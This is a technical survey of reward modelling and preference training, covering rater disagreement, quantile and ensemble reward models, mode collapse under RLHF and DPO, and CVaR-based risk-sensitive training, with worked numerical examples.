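| HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |

The ranges cover three sources of threshold labels. Predicting a variance made little difference without the thresholds. The thresholds did not always help, and on another benchmark, PPE-P, one threshold version scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% scored by the Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref.

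The threshold labels in these experiments came from three models rather than people. One was an existing Skywork reward model, and the other two were DeepSeek language models acting as judges. The Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so some of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model. Copying can't explain all of it, because the version trained on HelpSteer3 with labels from the smaller DeepSeek judge scored 83.8%, higher than the judge's own 81.7%.

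A bigger problem for measuring disagreement is that the formula needs the share of raters who would pass an answer, but each source gave every answer only one score, and therefore one verdict per threshold. A reward model trained on these verdicts learns how predictable the judge is, which may differ from how much people disagree.

The thresholds were also poorly placed for studying tails, at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Safety made up only 10% of the DeepSeek judges' overall score, so an answer with 10 out of 10 for everything else and 1 for safety would score 9.1. None of this affects the proof, and a developer could use the same method with human raters and a lower threshold that marks answers that could seriously hurt someone.

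### Checking predicted disagreement against people

When a 60–40 split appears in the labels, it could mean that 60% of people firmly prefer one answer, or that everyone is unsure and picks it 60% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows how to separate persistent disagreement from noise by asking some raters the same question twice:

(how often two raters disagree) − (how often one rater disagrees with themselves) = τ/2

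Here τ is the variance of raters' underlying leanings, with the two choices coded as +1 and −1. In a 60–40 split, two random raters disagree 48% of the time. If everyone is equally unsure, one rater asked twice also gives different answers 48% of the time, so τ is zero. If everyone has a firm view, nobody changes their answer and τ is 0.96. A developer who collects only one label per rater and pair cannot tell these cases apart by this method. The repeated questions also need to be far enough apart that raters don't remember their first answer.

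Tests against repeated human ratings give mixed results. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its reward model predicted distributions with several peaks more often where human raters disagreed more. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found a moderate correlation between the predicted and actual variance of ratings. The models did worse on items that split raters into opposing groups and often underestimated the opposition, which is a worrying weakness if predicted disagreement is used as a warning sign.

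Asking a language model to predict how annotators will split may be no better. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset of short text pairs on which human annotators often disagree. The model's prediction error was three times what sampling annotators alone would produce, while its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100.

### Quantile reward models

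Quantile regression predicts quantiles of a distribution directly, without assuming a bell curve. For the 5% quantile, the loss is 0.95 times the error when the prediction is too high and 0.05 times the error when it is too low. An overestimate therefore adds 19 times as much loss as an underestimate of the same size, and the average loss is smallest when 5% of the scores fall below the prediction. Changing the weights gives any other quantile.

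This loss needs numerical scores, which preference labels do not provide. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) took scores for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code style, from eight datasets that rate responses individually. For each attribute, he fitted 19 quantiles from 5% to 95%, using features from a fixed 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. He used pairwise labels only afterwards, to train a small network that sets the weight of each attribute for a given prompt. So the information about spread comes from the numerical scores, not the comparisons.

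That spread includes more than rater disagreement. If the dataset contains one score per response, the model can only learn how scores vary among responses with similar features. Some of this variation may come from differences in quality that the features do not capture. Some of the scores also came from language models.

Combining the attributes can hide conflicts between them. Dorka calculates each quantile of the final distribution as a weighted average of the attributes' quantiles. If an answer is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the two attributes have equal weight, every quantile of the final distribution is 0.5 and the answer looks uncontroversial. A mixture of the two distributions would put half the probability at 0 and half at 1, so its low quantiles would be 0 and would reveal the conflict.

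The resulting model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that predicts one number per attribute. The RewardBench score uses only the mean of the predicted distribution, so it does not measure whether the quantiles are right. Dorka also trained a policy to avoid low predicted scores, but evaluated that policy with the same reward model.

### Noise that varies between prompts

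DPO normally assumes that raters are equally noisy on every prompt. Since binary choices reveal only the ratio of the score gap to the noise, Khorasani and colleagues add information about how strongly raters preferred the winner. Their main method replaces the score gap in the DPO loss with

(score gap − margin) / q(x)

The margin is larger when raters report a stronger preference, and q(x) is a noise scale for the prompt. Dividing by a large q(x) makes the loss less sensitive to whether the score gap exceeds the margin. A variant divides only the score gap by q(x), so noisier prompts need a larger gap to reach the same margin.

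Known margins can sometimes determine the noise scale. Suppose raters compare A with B, B with C, and A with C, and the values of the formula above are known for all three comparisons. Add the values for the first two and subtract the third. The score gaps cancel, which leaves

−(margin for A over B + margin for B over C − margin for A over C) / q(x)

If all three margins are 1, this equals −1/q(x), which gives the noise scale. If the margin for A over C is 2 instead, the margins also cancel, so q(x) could have any value. In general, the scale is identifiable unless we can assign each answer a fixed number so that every margin is the difference between the numbers of the two answers compared.

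Most prompts in real datasets have only one pair of answers, so this condition fails. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict q(x) from features of the prompt, and restricted its output to between 0.5 and 2. They trained it on the gap between the reported strength of preference and the score differences of five preliminary policies, each tested on prompts it had not been trained on.

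The best version, which also adjusts for response length, beat ordinary DPO on 65.3% of 800 test prompts, as scored by a Skywork reward model, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the starting policy. With the noise scale fixed at 1, the figure was 56.6%. The learned scale therefore seems useful for training, but Khorasani and colleagues warn that it may not measure rater noise. They prove that, without the length adjustment, a prompt whose answers vary more in length can get a larger q(x) even if nothing else differs. Also, q(x) is one number for the whole prompt, so it cannot show that one answer is more controversial than another.

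### Ensembles and calibration

The reward models in an ensemble have different random starting points, and sometimes different samples of the data, so the differences between their scores reflect model uncertainty. The scores need a common zero point. If one of two models scored every output 50 points higher than the other, the standard deviation of their scores would be 35 for each output, even though both models gave the same gaps between outputs. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison from ETH Zurich, therefore adds a penalty that keeps scores centred on zero. Another penalty keeps each small scoring network close to its own random starting point, so that the networks do not become too similar.

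The comparison covers two kinds of ensemble and two alternatives. One alternative, dropout, randomly switches off parts of a single model and measures how much its scores change. The other puts a probability distribution over the weights of the final scoring layer. Its uncertainty for an output with features z is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the matrix H accumulates the differences between outputs that raters compared. The uncertainty is large when the output differs from others in ways that the comparisons did not cover, so it is a sensible way to find unusual outputs that need more labels.

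No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that build on fixed features did much better with a starting model that its developers had already tuned for reward modelling. A reward model is well calibrated if, among the pairs for which it predicts an 80% preference for one output, raters prefer that output about 80% of the time. The average calibration error was typically below 10 percentage points. The error for the upper and lower bounds on these probabilities was typically below 4 points, but it rose sharply for one ensemble with a 32-billion-parameter base model.

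These results are reasonable for ordinary comparisons, but they are weak evidence about rare failures. The calibration error is an average over all pairs, so a type of failure that appears in one pair in 1,000 can add at most 0.1 percentage points. The error for the bounds counts only results that fall outside them, so very wide bounds would pass. Both measures test preference probabilities, which barely change once the gap between two scores is large. A reward model could therefore be perfectly calibrated on this test and still score a disaster at −10 when it belongs at −200.

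### Combining the predictions with samples from the policy

To estimate all three kinds of variance, a developer can train an ensemble of reward models that each predict a mean and a variance, then draw many outputs from the policy and score each one with every member of the ensemble. For output y, member k predicts a mean μₖ(y) and a variance sₖ(y)², and m(y) is the average of μₖ(y) across members.

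By the law of total variance, the variance of any quantity equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within the groups. Applying this twice, first to outputs and then to members of the ensemble, splits the total into three parts:

- policy spread is the variance of m(y) across outputs
- model uncertainty is the variance of μₖ(y) across members, averaged over outputs
- rater disagreement is sₖ(y)², averaged over outputs and members

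The total is the variance in value if the developer picks an output, an ensemble member and a rater at random. It is meaningful only if the members share a common scale, and the prompts must share it too if the developer pools them. The model therefore needs quality thresholds or something similar to set that scale.

Total variance alone can be misleading. Risky's policy spread is about 404. Steady always produces the same output, so it has none, but if raters' values for that output had a standard deviation of 20, its total variance would be 400. The totals are almost the same, but the developer would need to make Risky's outputs more consistent and find out why raters disagree about Steady's.

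CVaR does not split into parts like this, so the developer has to decide whether to average over raters before calculating it. Suppose 95% of raters value Steady's output at 2 and the other 5% value it at −18. The average is still 1. If the developer averages over raters first, Steady's CVaR at 5% is 1, because every output has the same average value. If the developer pools all combinations of outputs and raters, the CVaR is −18. The first figure describes the worst outputs for the average person, and the second describes individual raters' worst experiences with the policy. The second cannot be calculated from a reward model that returns only an average score.

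Averaging the members' scores hides model uncertainty, so it is better to calculate CVaR separately for each member. If three members put Risky's disaster at −200, −90 and −10 and agree about everything else, its CVaR at 5% is −38.4, −16.4 and −0.4 respectively. Drawing more samples from the policy would not narrow this range, because the members disagree about how bad the disaster is, not how often it happens.

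## What ordinary preference training does to the variety of outputs

The developer then trains the policy against the reward model. The ordinary objective sets no target for how varied the outputs should be, and training usually makes models more repetitive. When a model gives much the same output nearly every time, researchers call it mode collapse. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 in 78% of calls.

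Policy spread is variation in the quality of outputs, which is different from variety in their text. Ten different jokes can be equally good, and two answers about ibuprofen that differ only in the dose can be 200 points apart in quality. Most research on mode collapse measures variety in wording or meaning, so it provides only indirect evidence about policy spread.

### Raters' preference for typical text

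Part of the cause may lie in the labels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar, predictable text even when a less typical answer is equally good. They call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the output's actual quality and α is the strength of the bias. The probability π_ref measures how typical the text is and comes from a base model, a language model before any fine-tuning.

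Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(r/β). If the same model serves as the reference policy, the added term contributes a factor of e^(α log π_ref / β), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The best policy is therefore

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × e^(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two equally good answers have reference probabilities of 60% and 40%. Without typicality bias, γ is 1 and training leaves the split unchanged. If α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, γ is 5. Raising the probabilities to the fifth power gives about 0.078 and 0.010, which rescale to 88% and 12%. Raters' slight preference for the more typical answer has reduced the other answer's probability from 40% to 12%, even though the two are equally good.

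To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response that was more likely under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. Increasing the difference in likelihood from one standard deviation below average to one above raised the chance of a higher helpfulness rating by 17–19 percentage points.

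In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was more likely under the base model in 52–62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. Zhang and colleagues did not match these pairs for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the labels in one dataset.

This is good evidence that ratings favour typical text, but some of that preference may be deserved. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a base model may assign the clearer one a higher probability. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, so a fair test has to hold overall value fixed.

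The measured bias is also probably too weak to cause mode collapse. The formula uses the probability of a whole output, but the HelpSteer estimate uses the average log-probability per token, where a token is a word or word fragment. If α = 0.57 applied to whole outputs and each token had a log-probability of −1, a 300-token answer would score 57 points below a 200-token one. Raters generally favour longer answers, so the per-token version is more plausible. In that version, the exponent for 200-token answers is 1 + α/(200β). With β = 0.1, that is 1.03 instead of 6.7, which barely changes a 60–40 split.

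Language models that act as raters may have a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that their apparent preference for their own writing is really a preference for text they can easily predict. The paper itself finds that later training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models can also favour the styles of model families common in their training data.

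### Narrowing with perfect labels

A policy's outputs can also become less varied even when the reward model represents raters perfectly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) first considers training without a KL penalty. If 51% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A gets a slightly higher score, and a policy that maximises the average score gives A every time.

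A KL penalty prevents this, but it pulls the policy towards the reference policy's habits. With β = 1, the probability of A when the policy chooses between A and B is

p(A) = p_ref(A) × p_rater(A) / [p_ref(A) × p_rater(A) + p_ref(B) × p_rater(B)]

where p_rater(A) is the share of raters who prefer A. Suppose 60% of raters prefer B, but the reference policy gives A 90% of the time. The trained policy still gives A 86% of the time. If the reference policy gives A 99% of the time, the figure is 98.5%, and the majority's preference has almost no effect. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. In their experiments, the reference policy often found one of two sampled responses vastly more likely than the other, possibly because the responses differed in length.

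Collapse becomes more likely as the KL penalty gets weaker. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With a penalty weight of β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies one output's odds relative to another by e^10, or about 22,000. Equally rewarded outputs keep their relative odds from the reference model whatever the value of β, so training never makes a rare good answer more common relative to an equally rewarded typical one. The paper concludes that the objective's optimum is itself collapsed, so a better optimiser would only reach collapse more reliably.

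This seems to contradict the common view that the KL penalty protects diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every output the reference policy can produce keeps a probability above zero. An output with a probability of one in 22,000 meets that condition. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a clearer account, in which maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse and the KL penalty only opposes it.

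The two explanations are compatible. Typicality bias turns ties between good answers into small reward gaps, and a weak KL penalty turns those gaps into large differences in probability. Both explanations concern preference training, but models lose much of their variety before it starts.

### Which training stage loses variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through fine-tuning on example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Zhang and colleagues did a similar study of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The table gives the percentage of the base model's variety that remained after each stage.

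| Model | Example answers | Preference training (DPO) | Checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Tulu 3 | 46% | 24% | not stated |

Fine-tuning on examples caused the largest loss of variety in all three models. Preference training removed another 22–23 percentage points in two of them but only 4 in Olmo 3 Think, which had little variety left. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The examples for Think came from two closely related models, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Instruct began from the fine-tuned version of Think, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the data.

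Jang and colleagues measured how far models' answers stray from a distribution they are told to follow, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30%. They used total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to correct the distribution. For OLMo-2, an earlier model in the same series, the distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after the last stage. The distance also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model whose developers describe fine-tuning it on examples but don't mention RLHF.

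Tuning may reduce variety more in larger models. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared stories written by base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller base models, but larger tuned models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller tuned models. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, training on more examples reduced variety further.

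Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the loss on an instruction-following test and 57–64% on mathematics, but 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests, where training mostly removed errors.

Ordinary evaluations may not detect the narrowing. On a creative-writing task, the effective number of different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the trained models, yet a language-model judge preferred the trained models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues more generally that measuring the quality of outputs one at a time cannot reveal mode collapse, because the repeated output may be very good.

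### Models that vary too much

A base model is a questionable standard, because some of its variety is undesirable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people instead. It measures the average similarity between two random responses to the same prompt, then divides the model's figure by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more than they do.

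The tests covered four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three public-opinion surveys, three of the four had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, so they were much more repetitive than the human respondents. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than the people whose solutions had been accepted.

Mode collapse is common, but a given model may not show it on a given task. Too much variety can also be a warning sign, because the extra programs may include faulty ones that no competent programmer would write.

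### Less variety is not less tail risk

Training is partly meant to narrow the range of outputs. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes making outputs more alike in specific respects, such as toxicity, as characteristic of alignment. Whether this reduces risk depends on which outputs remain, since a policy could also become uniform by always being toxic.

If raters miss a failure completely, it scores the same as a good answer. Suppose the reference policy produces one good answer 99% of the time and such a failure 1% of the time. Sharpening with γ = 5 then cuts the failure's probability to about one in 10 billion. If the failure's probability starts at 60% instead, the same sharpening raises it to 88%. A failure that raters notice gets a lower score, which counteracts this increase.

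A rare failure can still be the most likely single output, because sharpening acts on exact texts. Suppose good answers have a total probability of 99%, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, while the failure has a probability of 1% and only one wording. The failure is then about ten times as likely as any one good wording, and with γ = 5 its probability rises from 1% to 99%. This example is extreme, and the per-token estimate of typicality bias implies much weaker sharpening, but it shows why a failure rate measured before training can be a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

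Sharpening can also concentrate failures on particular prompts. Suppose a policy fails 60% of the time on one prompt in 100 and 1% of the time on the others, with a single good answer to each prompt. With γ = 5, its overall failure rate falls from 1.6% to 0.9%, but nearly all the remaining failures come from the one prompt, where it fails 88% of the time. A user who tries that prompt three times has a 69% chance of getting three bad answers, up from 22%. A developer who tests only the other prompts will see almost no failures.

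Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, provide some evidence of this pattern. Karouzos and colleagues found that every model they studied was less accurate when they took the most frequent of 16 answers than when they took its single most probable answer. They conclude that loss of diversity amplifies the error when the dominant answer is wrong. But the comparison does not show that training increased the error rate, because taking the most frequent answer also made the base model less accurate.

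Asking a different model may not add variety either. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports that a base model from one family can predict which answers a trained model from another family will collapse onto. If the shared answer is harmful, many products may fail on the same prompt.

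No published study appears to have tracked both variety and rare failures through the stages of training. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt, down to rates of about 1 in 10,000 outputs, but does not measure variety. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also studies rare outputs and notes that safety training can suppress unsafe behaviour without eliminating it.

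Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing variety and rare failures together when they checked whether their method for increasing variety made six models less safe. On 353 harmful prompts, the average refusal rate was 98.2% with ordinary prompting and 97.5% with the basic version of their method, a small difference compared with the variation between models. But the prompts were openly harmful and the researchers did not compare training stages, so the result provides little evidence about rare failures on ordinary prompts. Researchers could run a better test with Olmo 3's public checkpoints by sampling many responses to the same prompts at each training stage and measuring both variety and the worst scores.

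### Restoring variety

Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. The idea is that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any request, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set. The table gives average diversity scores out of 100.

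| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement in variety from verbalized sampling comes from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as requesting all the answers in one list, or slightly worse.

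The probabilities a model states can still be informative. In Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's average error was 0.52 when it sampled from a distribution and 0.03 when it described the same distribution. But a stated distribution need not match the policy's behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, it said California 95% of the time, whereas the probabilities it stated for the 50 states were close to how often each appears in web text. A developer therefore can't ask a policy how often it gives dangerous advice and rely on the answer.

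Xiao and colleagues instead change the training objective. Their matching regularization replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for unlikely outputs, −log π(y | x), which makes each output's optimal probability proportional to e^(r(x, y)). If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the policy then produces A and B in a ratio of 60 to 40. At first this made a small model, OPT-1.3B, produce gibberish, because there are far more meaningless texts than meaningful ones and the reward model had not learned to score them. The researchers fixed this by keeping the KL penalty for outputs that are unlikely under the reference policy. Compared with ordinary RLHF, their method reduced the divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for pairs of responses and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

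Matching raters' proportions makes sense for questions of taste, but it can preserve failures. The half-noticed failure described earlier won 30% of its comparisons with an ordinary answer, so a policy that matched those preferences would produce it 30% of the time when choosing between the two.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy has a similar weakness. They raise the reward of good but unlikely outputs until all good outputs have the same probability under the optimal policy. For two equally good answers at 60% and 40%, the less likely one gets a bonus of β × log(1.5). They report greater diversity with no loss of quality. But if the reward model scores a rare failure as a good answer, this method makes the failure as common as the best answers.

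To preserve variety, Springer and colleagues label pretraining documents with descriptions of their content. The model picks a description before writing each answer, and they prevent fine-tuning from changing how it picks. In their tests, this reduced the loss of diversity by up to a factor of six, but it requires changes to pretraining.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on responses with the variety they want, as in the set-comparison experiments with balanced images. Skobelev and colleagues did this with human survey answers and programs. With enough survey data, all four models reached median ratios close to 1. On the programming problems, fine-tuning brought the ratios closer to 1, raising those below 1 and lowering those above it.

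They also proved that a model's average similarity differs from its target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. This guarantee is useful for variety but weak for tail risk. If the target always gives Risky's good answer and the model gives the disaster 1% of the time, the divergence is −log(0.99), or about 0.01. The model would match the target's variety almost perfectly, but its CVaR at 5% would still be −38.4.

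## Training a policy on its worst outputs

Developers can also train against rare failures directly with risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, which replaces the average score with a measure that gives low scores more weight. This requires cardinal scores, and it helps only with failures that the reward model scores below ordinary answers.

### Objectives that give low scores more weight

The most common choice is CVaR. In the threshold form introduced earlier, training looks for the policy π and threshold η that maximise

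η − (1/α) × average of max(η − r(x, y), 0)

where α is the fraction of outputs in the tail, such as 0.05. For a given policy, the best threshold is its α quantile.

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) showed how to estimate the gradient of CVaR from samples. With N sampled outputs, a standard estimate is

(1/(αN)) × sum of (r(x, y) − η) × ∇ log π(y | x), over outputs that score below η

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the policy's parameters that most increases the output's log-probability. Since r − η is negative for outputs below the threshold, the update makes each of them less likely, in proportion to its distance from the threshold. Outputs above the threshold get no weight.

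CVaR at 5% is also the lowest average score an adversary could cause by multiplying each output's probability by at most 20. For Risky, the adversary would raise the disaster's probability from 1% to 20%, which gives an average score of 0.2 × (−200) + 0.8 × 2 = −38.4. CVaR therefore suits a developer who suspects failures will be several times more common in use than in testing.

The entropic risk measure has no threshold. It is

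−(1/λ) × log(average of e^(−λ r(x, y)))

where a larger λ means more risk aversion. As λ approaches zero, it approaches the average score, and as λ grows, it approaches the score of the worst possible output. Risky's value is −4.3 with λ = 0.01 and −154 with λ = 0.1, while Steady's is always 1. For small λ, the measure is roughly the mean minus λ/2 times the variance, so it penalises policy spread almost directly. Every output affects the gradient, but low-scoring ones count exponentially more.

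### A worst-20% update with ten outputs

Suppose a developer samples ten outputs for one prompt. Their average score is 1, and the average of the worst two is −7. The table shows each output's weight in an ordinary update, which compares scores with the average, and in a worst-20% update with two thresholds.

| Score | Ordinary update | Worst 20%, threshold 1 | Worst 20%, threshold −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
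| 5 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (two outputs) | +0.3 each | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (two outputs) | +0.2 each | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (two outputs) | +0.1 each | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| −10 | −1.1 | −5.5 | −3 |

Any threshold between −4 and 1 gives the same CVaR for this batch, but the choice determines whether one output or two affect the update. The other eight outputs take just as much work to generate and score, but are used only to locate the threshold.

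A failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs would be missing from 99% of batches of ten. In those batches, the two lowest-scoring outputs would be ordinary answers with minor faults, and training would target those instead. As Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, training directly lowers an output's probability only if the policy samples it. Otherwise the probability falls only if training raises the probability of other outputs or the policy generalises from similar ones. As training succeeds, failures become rarer and produce fewer updates.

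*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) tries to waste less data by mixing a policy trained on CVaR with one trained on the average. But both policies are trained to get high scores, so the mixture does not search for failures.

Some of the inefficiency is unavoidable. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, studied a learner that repeatedly chooses among A options with unknown score distributions. Its regret is the total amount by which its choices fall short of the option with the best CVaR. They proved that, for any learner, there is a problem on which the regret over K rounds is at least a constant times √(AK/α). A learner could therefore need four times as many rounds at α = 5% as at α = 20% to reach the same average shortfall per round.

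The proof uses options that look almost alike. If one option succeeds 95% of the time and another 96%, and success scores 1 and failure 0, their averages differ by 0.01, but their CVaRs at 5% are 0 and 0.2.

### Where the KL penalty goes

Risk-sensitive training usually keeps a KL penalty, and its position in the formula matters a great deal. Liu, Wu and colleagues, whose method is described below, apply CVaR to the score after subtracting the penalty:

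r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Under the best policy for ordinary RLHF, each output's probability is π_ref × e^(r/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the expression above gives β log Z(x) for every output. A bad output has a low score, but the policy makes it rarer than under π_ref, and the resulting change in the penalty term exactly offsets the low score.

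The penalised scores therefore have no tail, so their CVaR equals their mean at every α. No other policy can have a higher CVaR, because CVaR never exceeds the mean and this policy has the highest possible mean. The same argument applies to the entropic measure. If a policy could take any form and training reached the optimum, the risk level would make no difference. Real policies have limited capacity and training stops early, so the risk level can still affect which outputs improve most.

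A developer could instead apply CVaR to the raw score and subtract the KL penalty separately. The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × e^(−max(η − r(x, y), 0)/(αβ))

With α = 5%, each point below the threshold counts 20 times as much as in ordinary training. The failure that raters notice half the time scored 0.85 points below an ordinary answer. If β = 1 and all other answers score the same, ordinary training cuts the odds of that failure by a factor of 2.3, and training with α = 5% cuts them by a factor of more than 20 million. But it would cut the odds of a harmless answer just as much if that answer scored 0.85 points lower because it was short or hesitant.

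### The tail of one prompt and the tail of all prompts

The main methods differ in whether they compare outputs to the same prompt or pool outputs across prompts. Comparing outputs to the same prompt can find a rare bad answer to an easy question, while pooling mostly finds difficult prompts. Pooling also needs scores on a common scale across prompts.

| Method | Where it looks for low scores |
|---|---|
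| Risk-averse RLHF | One output per prompt, ranked across all prompts in a batch |
| Risk-conditioned RLHF | Several outputs per prompt, with a separate threshold for each prompt |
| Risk-sensitive preference games | An output's win probabilities against different responses to the same prompt |
| RePULSe | A second model's samples of low-scoring outputs to each prompt |
| RA-PbRL | The distribution of total reward from one starting point |

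### Risk-averse RLHF

Chaudhary and colleagues begin with a model fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. In each round, they sample a batch of prompts, generate one output for each, and score the outputs. At first they train on the whole batch, because a policy trained only on its failures has no good outputs to learn from. They then gradually drop the highest-scoring outputs until only the worst fraction α remains. For example, with a batch of 100 and α = 0.4, training might use all 100 outputs for the first 30 rounds, then drop about one more each round until 40 remain.

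The experiments used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). One task was to complete film reviews positively, and the other two were to continue Wikipedia comments and passages from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset without toxicity. The table gives GPT-2's average scores on the worst prompts, where higher is better.

| Task | Fine-tuned only | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
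| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The improvements on the two toxicity tasks are large compared with the variation across three training runs. The film-review result is less certain, with standard deviations of 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. GPT-J's score on film reviews rose from −1.51 to −1.11, but this result comes from a single run that covered only 70% of the training data.

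These are averages over difficult prompts, not over the worst outputs. For film reviews, a prompt counted as difficult if the opening itself scored −2.5 or less. Liu, Wu and colleagues describe the method as optimising CVaR separately for each prompt, but its algorithm draws one output per prompt and ranks the whole batch. The results show that the method helps with hostile openings, but they provide little evidence about a policy that usually answers a question well and occasionally answers it terribly.

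The scores came from existing sentiment and toxicity classifiers, so the experiment does not test whether preference labels can supply the information that risk-averse training needs. The experiment also shows that a policy can score well without writing sensibly. One prompt describes a film as awful and its plot as stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved" and scored 0.69, while the model trained with ordinary RLHF wrote a more critical continuation and scored −1.50.

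The risk-averse version was slightly less fluent than ordinary RLHF. On film reviews, its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of texts, was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for ordinary RLHF. In a comparison of settings, reducing α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Even with α at 0.2, the model trains on a fifth of all outputs, so a failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs would make up at most 0.5% of the training data.

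### One model for several risk levels

Risk-averse RLHF requires a new training run for each α. Liu, Wu and colleagues train one policy that receives α along with the prompt, so a developer can choose the risk level when using it. A small second network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and risk level.

Each training step draws several outputs per prompt and adjusts both the policy and the network that predicts the threshold. If more than a fraction α of the outputs fall below the predicted threshold, the threshold moves down, and if fewer do, it moves up. The policy's update treats all outputs above the threshold as equally good and subtracts 1/α points for each point an output falls below it.

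Using the risk level α to alter some of the model's parameters worked better than writing it in the prompt. In the preferred version, a small network uses α to mix five sets of adjustments to the attention layers. This added about 1% to the parameters of the 70-million-parameter model in the main experiments and 8% to training time.

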